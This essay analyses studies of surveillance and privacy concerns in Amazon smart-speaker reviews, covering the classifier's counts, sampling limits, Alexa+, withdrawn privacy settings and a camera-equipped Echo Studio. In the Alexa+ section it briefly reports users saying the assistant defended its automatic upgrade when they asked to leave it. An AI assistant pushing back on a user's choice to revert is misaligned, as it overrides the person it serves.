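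The two studies also differ in the products and reviewers they cover. Fruchter and Liccardi studied five devices and used only reviews from verified purchasers, while Protick and colleagues studied 24 devices and mention no such restriction.

Comparing the 0.05% of reviewers in the MIT collection who described the device as a spy with the 1.56% in the new collection who raised surveillance would be even more misleading. The first figure covers only reviewers who used that particular image and whose review the dictionary had caught, while the second covers every kind of worry about being watched or overheard. The roughly thirtyfold difference between them therefore doesn't show a thirtyfold increase in concern.

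Researchers could settle the question by running the same classifier on the MIT reviews and having people check a few thousand from each collection. A current language model would probably classify the reviews better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at little cost.

### Five years of level counts

The classifier treats every year alike, so its results over time should be more informative than a comparison between studies. Protick and colleagues plotted the number of reviews in each quarter for the top three themes of each device. For speakers, the plot covers 2018 to 2023. They call the number of surveillance reviews "fairly stable" over five years, with peaks mostly in January.

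The January reviews contained many mentions of "gift", "holiday" and "Christmas". This supports Christmas as an explanation for the rise in the Arizona State plot around the turn of the year in 2016–17. If surveillance complaints usually peak in January, we don't need a murder case to explain that rise. The paper doesn't give the share of January reviews that raise surveillance concerns, so we can't tell whether people who receive a speaker as a gift are more suspicious or there are just more new reviewers in January.

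Protick and colleagues argue that more people probably owned speakers each year, so a steady number of complaints means a fall relative to the number of owners. They suggest that the devices had improved or that customers had become resigned, but say that both explanations are speculation.

Dividing the number of complaints by the number of owners is the wrong way to measure how common concerns are in reviews, because reviews come mainly from new buyers. If a million households bought their first speaker every year, ownership would rise while the number of new reviewers stayed the same. A steady number of complaints would then mean that a steady share of reviews raised concerns. American ownership did grow in these years, but that doesn't show how many speaker reviews from each year are in the collection.

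The researchers needed to divide the number of surveillance reviews in each quarter by the number of all speaker reviews in that quarter. They had the dates to do this but plotted counts instead, explaining that they were interested in total contributions from users. They also mention a proportion of "around 5% per year", which must be for all three types of device together, since it is almost twice the overall figure for speakers.

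To illustrate how much is missing, suppose that 23 speaker reviews raised concerns about surveillance in one quarter of 2019 and another 23 in one quarter of 2022.

| All speaker reviews, 2019 quarter | All speaker reviews, 2022 quarter | Change in the share raising surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Falls from 2.3% to 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | Stays at 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | Rises from 1.2% to 2.3% |

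All three rows fit a level plot.

The last row is more plausible than it sounds because of how the researchers chose products. They took speakers that Amazon displayed in May 2023, so reviews of models that had disappeared from the first page by then are missing. The 2018 reviews in the collection are about the few models that lasted five years, or whose product pages did. Protick and colleagues acknowledge in their January 2026 preprint that the search process influenced how much historical data they had for each type of device. Plots built this way can't show how the market grew. The fitness tracker plot, for example, starts in 2021, although people had been buying trackers for years before that.

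Losing old speaker models could also distort the share. The collection is missing complaints about any speaker that a company withdrew because customers disliked it, but it includes reviews of any speaker that stayed on sale for years because customers loved it.

The same objection applies to the "stark growth" that the researchers report for cameras, which they take as a sign that companies aren't fixing the problem. If the overall proportion stayed at around 5% a year while the number of camera complaints rose sharply, the number of reviews in the collection must have grown quickly too, which may explain much of the increase.

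Chance also limits what the speaker plot can show. The 501 surveillance reviews span a little more than five years, which averages about 23 a quarter, and chance alone would move a typical quarter's count between roughly 14 and 32. Even in yearly totals, a drop of about 25%, from 107 one year to 79 the next, would only just exceed normal random variation. The surveys found that owners' worry fell by only about a tenth after 2020, which is too little to show up in a plot like this one.

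If the 2019 reports of staff listening had doubled the number of surveillance complaints for a quarter, from about 23 to 46, the increase would have been hard to miss. The paper mentions no such peak in the spring or summer of 2019. However, it says only that the peaks were "mostly" in January, and the collection may contain few reviews from 2019. The lack of a reported peak is therefore moderate evidence that the news had no large effect on reviews.

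### From 5,000 visible reviews to 100, and sometimes eight

Continuing the series after May 2023 would be harder because, towards the end of the collection, Amazon cut the number of reviews that outsiders could gather from 5,000 to 100, apparently per product. The old limit already restricted studies of popular speakers. For the first Echo Dot studies, Fruchter and Liccardi had obtained 65,503 Amazon reviews of that one model.

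A researcher who collected 100 reviews of each of 24 speakers would have 2,400 reviews. If 2.64% of them raised a concern, that would be about 63 reviews, compared with 847 in the existing collection. The margin of error from chance alone would grow from about 0.2 percentage points to 0.6, so a true share of 2.6% could easily appear as 2.0% or 3.3%. Dividing the 63 reviews among several years would leave very few to plot for each year.

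It also matters which 100 reviews Amazon shows. If they are the newest, researchers can't collect older ones. If they are the ones that shoppers marked as helpful, they are probably longer than average and cover more subjects, including privacy. The paper doesn't state the order in which its program collected reviews, so the old limit may have had a similar effect on products with more than 5,000 reviews.

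Researchers could get round the limit by collecting the newest 100 reviews of each speaker every month. That would bring in up to 28,800 reviews a year for 24 products, enough for a decent estimate of the annual share that raise concerns. It would only cover the period from the month collection starts, which is why the 2023 collection is valuable. Protick and colleagues promise to publish it. If they include the dates and product codes, other researchers could calculate the missing quarterly shares and separate the brands. They wrote in the paper's checklist that they wanted to anonymise the reviews first.

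Since then, even some ordinary shoppers have lost full access to reviews. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that Amazon had mistaken customers for data-collecting bots and was showing them only eight reviews per product, without the usual sorting and filtering tools. They had to ask Amazon to restore the rest and wait up to five business days for a reply. Amazon called the cases isolated, but Android Authority traced complaints back to the previous November. Amazon said it was trying to stop unauthorised data collection, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Limits How Many Reviews Shoppers Can Read*.

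If the eight reviews were a random selection, the chance that a shopper looking at a speaker would see at least one concern review is

1 − (1 − 0.0264)⁸ = 19%

Without a search tool, the other 81% couldn't find one however much they cared about the subject.

Amazon has every review, and reported receiving nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings across its shops in one year. It also uses AI to write a short summary of what customers frequently mention about a product. These summaries will probably omit a subject that comes up in one in 38 speaker reviews.

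## Cloud-only processing, Alexa+ and reviews since 2023

The reviews that Protick and colleagues classified end in May 2023. Since then, Amazon has withdrawn a setting that kept voice recordings on the device, moved many customers to a new assistant that often lets them continue a conversation without repeating the wake word, and put a camera in one of its speakers. These changes give worried customers new things to write about, but there seems to be no published figure for the share of later reviews that raise the concern, so we don't know whether it has risen.

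### The setting that Amazon withdrew

Until 28 March 2025, owners of three Echo models could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With this setting on, the device turned spoken requests into text and sent Amazon only the text, according to TWiT's *Amazon Quietly Ending Voice Recording Privacy Feature on Select Echo Devices*. Amazon still received what people asked Alexa, but not the sound of their voices or whatever else the microphones had picked up in the room.

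The three models were the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and the setting worked only for American customers who used the device in English, Newsday reported. Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used it. That probably understates the demand, because the figure seems to include customers whose devices didn't offer the setting. If one customer in twenty had a suitable device (an invented figure), the share of them who used it could have been as high as

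0.03% ÷ 0.05 = 0.6%

That is still very few, though some owners may not have known about the setting.

Amazon told customers in an email, quoted by Gizmodo, that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". This explains why the new features need the cloud, but not why someone who only wanted the old Alexa to set timers had to lose the setting. Amazon may not have wanted to maintain it for so few people. It also had a financial reason to focus on generative AI. According to The Independent, Amazon lost more than $25 billion on Alexa devices between 2017 and 2021 and hoped the technology would turn the business around.

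Amazon switched the remaining users of the setting to "Don't save recordings", which deletes each recording once Alexa has handled the request. At the same time, it made that option incompatible with Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking and can read out that person's calendar. Customers who had kept their recordings off Amazon's servers now had to let Amazon store them if they wanted Voice ID.

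If reviewers resemble customers in general, fewer than three in 10,000 had used the setting, so the change directly affected hardly any of them. A rise in concern reviews in the spring of 2025 would have to come mainly from people who had read about the change.

### What owners can still refuse

Amazon's help pages from 2026 describe the remaining choices.

| What Amazon does | What the owner can do about it |
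|---|---|
| Receives a recording of each spoken request | Type the request instead, or not ask |
| Stores the recording | Choose "Don't save recordings" and lose Voice ID |
| Keeps a written transcript | Delete it at any time |
| Uses recordings to improve its services | Change this in the privacy settings |
| Listens for follow-up requests without a wake word | Turn off Follow-Up Mode |

Deleting a recording doesn't delete everything that came from it. Amazon may keep a record of the products a customer searched for and what Alexa did in response. It may also keep using systems it trained on the recording. While a deletion is in progress, the data can still affect Alexa's answers.

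Some Echos can still carry out a few requests without the internet, such as switching on a light. They send Amazon the recordings when the connection returns, so offline use doesn't replace the old setting.

### Alexa+ and follow-up requests

Alexa+ is the version of Alexa that uses generative AI. It can hold longer conversations, make restaurant reservations and remember what people tell it. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription scheme, get it at no extra cost. Other customers pay $19.99 a month for the full service. They can try it free on a phone or the web, but Amazon's *General Questions about Alexa+* states that there is no free version for Echo devices.

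Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow-Up Mode, which lets the device stream further requests without a new wake word. This is the most important difference for the worry about listening. On some Echo Shows, a person facing the screen can also interrupt Alexa without saying its name. Amazon admits that Alexa sometimes makes mistakes here, for example when someone asks it a question and then turns to talk to another person in the room. If a customer leaves Alexa+, Follow-Up Mode stays on until they turn it off.

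This creates a second source of accidental recordings:

extra recordings a month = requests a month × chance that Alexa mistakes other talk for a follow-up

If a household made 300 requests a month and the speaker mistakenly recorded again after one in 100, it would make three extra recordings a month. The request count and error rate are invented, but three is more than the 2.4 false wakes a month that the court order in the Alexa case implies. The number would also grow with use, and Amazon (2026) reports that customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much. However, these recordings start just after a deliberate request, when people are more likely to notice the light than when a television programme wakes the speaker.

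Alexa+ also shares more of what people say. When someone asks a music app for a holiday playlist, Amazon may pass on details from earlier conversations about snorkelling gear and beaches. App developers receive text, not voice recordings. At home, anyone who uses the speaker may be able to hear notes that someone else asked Alexa to remember. A customer could reasonably object to either practice even if Alexa never activated by accident.

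In January 2026 Amazon began moving Prime members to Alexa+ automatically. They could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus", but TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that some Reddit users complained this didn't work, and a handful said the assistant answered by defending the upgrade. The headline's "without warning" may be too strong, since Android Authority described a message telling members about the upgrade. If the automatic upgrade also turned on Follow-Up Mode, some people's devices began responding to more of their speech, a change they hadn't asked for.

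### An Echo Studio with a camera

On 28 October 2026 Amazon started selling a version of the Echo Studio, its most expensive speaker without a screen, with a built-in camera. The Echo Studio with Home Camera costs $249.99. Owners can hold up a board game and have Alexa explain the rules, or view the room from their phone while they are out. Amazon kept the $219.99 version on sale "for those who prefer no camera" (quoted in Popa, 2026, *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*).

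Amazon says that one button turns off both the microphones and the camera, and that an indicator shows when the camera is streaming images or video to the cloud. The button doesn't help someone who wants to talk to Alexa without being on camera. On the 2025 Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11, which have the same kind of button, owners can turn off the camera alone in the settings, according to Amazon's *Enable or Disable the Camera on Your Echo Show 8*. The camera is on by default. TechRadar's *Echo Show 8 (4th gen, 2025) review* lists the lack of a physical shutter as a drawback, and a shutter would be easier to check than a setting.

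The 2025 models can also combine sound, ultrasound and changes in Wi-Fi signals to sense what is happening nearby. A bedside clock that Amazon announced in October 2026 has no camera but can use ultrasound to detect breathing. This sleep sensing is off unless the owner turns it on. Amazon also advertised an improvement of nearly 50% in wake-word detection for the 2025 range. That could mean fewer missed wake words, fewer accidental activations or both. Customers who worry about listening would care mainly about accidental activations.

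### Studies that look newer than their data

Two papers from 2024 might seem to fill the gap after May 2023, but neither does.

*The Best Ends by the Best Means* covers reviews of phone apps, including 200 for the Alexa app. Forty of these raised an ethical concern, and 25 (12.5% of the 200) were about privacy. That is nearly five times the 2.64% that Protick and colleagues' classifier flagged in speaker reviews. Although the paper was published in 2024, its Alexa reviews date from November 2015 to March 2021.

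The figure also includes complaints that aren't about listening. Some reviewers complained that the device listened to their conversations, but others resented having to install the app, or its requests for data that seemed irrelevant. Even for app reviews, the figure is a rough estimate. If the 200 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 18%.

*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) draws on Reddit posts, including some from its Amazon Echo and Google Home forums. The researchers searched for keywords related to privacy, security and shared homes and found 58 relevant posts, then dropped 12 that seemed to come from experts. The remaining 46 can show what people who share a home worry about, but not how common the worry is, because the researchers searched for posts on that subject and didn't compare them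 with the forums' other posts.

CNET's early 2025 survey doesn't fill the gap either, since it wasn't about listening.

### What people said in 2025 and 2026

The published reactions are examples of what people said and can't show how often others said the same.

Writing about the March change on his own website, Werdmuller (2025) advised people, especially journalists and activists, not to keep any smart speaker in a room used for sensitive conversations. Gizmodo suggested that giving up Alexa might be the only sure way to keep one's voice from Amazon. Both are opinions about what owners should do and don't show that many owners did it.

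The blog Pluralistic went further, claiming in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Amazon annihilates Alexa privacy settings, turns on continuous, nonconsensual audio uploading* that every Echo would stop processing audio itself and upload "all the audio it captures". This is wrong. Most Echo models had never offered the setting, so nothing changed for their owners. By Amazon's account, the device also still detects the wake word itself and normally sends nothing until it does. The laboratory tests supporting this account predate the change, so a new test on speakers with Alexa+ would be better evidence. A customer who read only the headline could easily have written in a review that the device now records everything.

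Iqbal, who led the advertising tests with invented Echo owners, criticized how little control people have over what happens to their data. He told the news service at WashU, his university, that "the lack of transparency results in a lack of trust". His criticism applies even if the speaker never records by accident.

The camera also drew some scepticism. *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* (Kerns, 2026) called Amazon's suggested uses contrived and pointed out that the best place for a loudspeaker may not give a good view of the room. Slashdot's *Amazon Puts a Camera In Its Echo Studio So Alexa Can See* (2026) filed the news under "always-watching", a joke that depends on the speaker having a camera.

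### What a new count would have to hold constant

A researcher who collected speaker reviews today and found a concern share of 4% couldn't conclude that concern had risen since 2023, partly because the products have changed. Echo Shows, which all have cameras, are Amazon's fastest-growing Echo line, growing more than 25% a year according to Popa, and the Echo Show had a much higher share of privacy words in the MIT reviews.

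Suppose that 2% of reviews raise a concern when the device has no camera and 6% do when it has one, in both 2023 and 2026. If camera models go from 10% to 30% of all reviews, the overall share changes from

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%

to

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%

Concern appears to grow by a third although neither group of buyers has changed. The researcher can avoid this by calculating the share for each type of device and combining the shares with the same weights every year. Both figures above would then be 2.4%.

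The retailer also has to stay the same, because the MIT rates differed by retailer. Even at one retailer, the proportion of fake reviews can change. Protick and colleagues relied on Amazon to remove fake reviews and accepted that some probably remained. If 26 of 1,000 genuine reviews raise a concern and a seller adds 200 fake ones that praise the sound, the share that raise one falls from 2.6% to 2.2%.

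The same classifier could miscount privacy complaints in newer reviews. It was trained on older reviews, before anyone could complain about getting Alexa+ without asking for it or about a clock monitoring their breathing, so it might miss some of the new complaints. It might also count too many, since its broad training labels could lead it to treat any angry review about the Alexa+ upgrade as a privacy concern. People would need to read a random sample of reviews from each year to measure both kinds of error. If a newer model replaced the classifier, it would have to label the old reviews too.

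Surveillance complaints in the 2023 collection mostly peaked in January, so the time of year matters when comparing reviews. A study of the October 2026 models that stopped in January would mainly contain reviews from early buyers and people who got one for Christmas. Its results should be compared with those from the same months after an earlier launch, not with a whole year of reviews.

The two versions of the Echo Studio are unusually well suited to comparison because, according to Kerns, the camera is the only difference in their hardware. Researchers could compare reviews from the same shop and the same weeks. But people who dislike cameras will tend to buy the version without one, which would make the camera's effect look smaller. Some of them may also write that they chose it for privacy, which a classifier could wrongly count as a concern about that speaker.

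If the true shares of reviews raising concerns were 2.6% for the version without the camera and 5.2% for the version with it, the researchers would need about 870 reviews of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the end of the 2023 study, Amazon let outsiders collect at most 100 reviews of each version. Samples of that size would contain, on average, about three reviews raising concerns for the version without the camera and five for the one with it.
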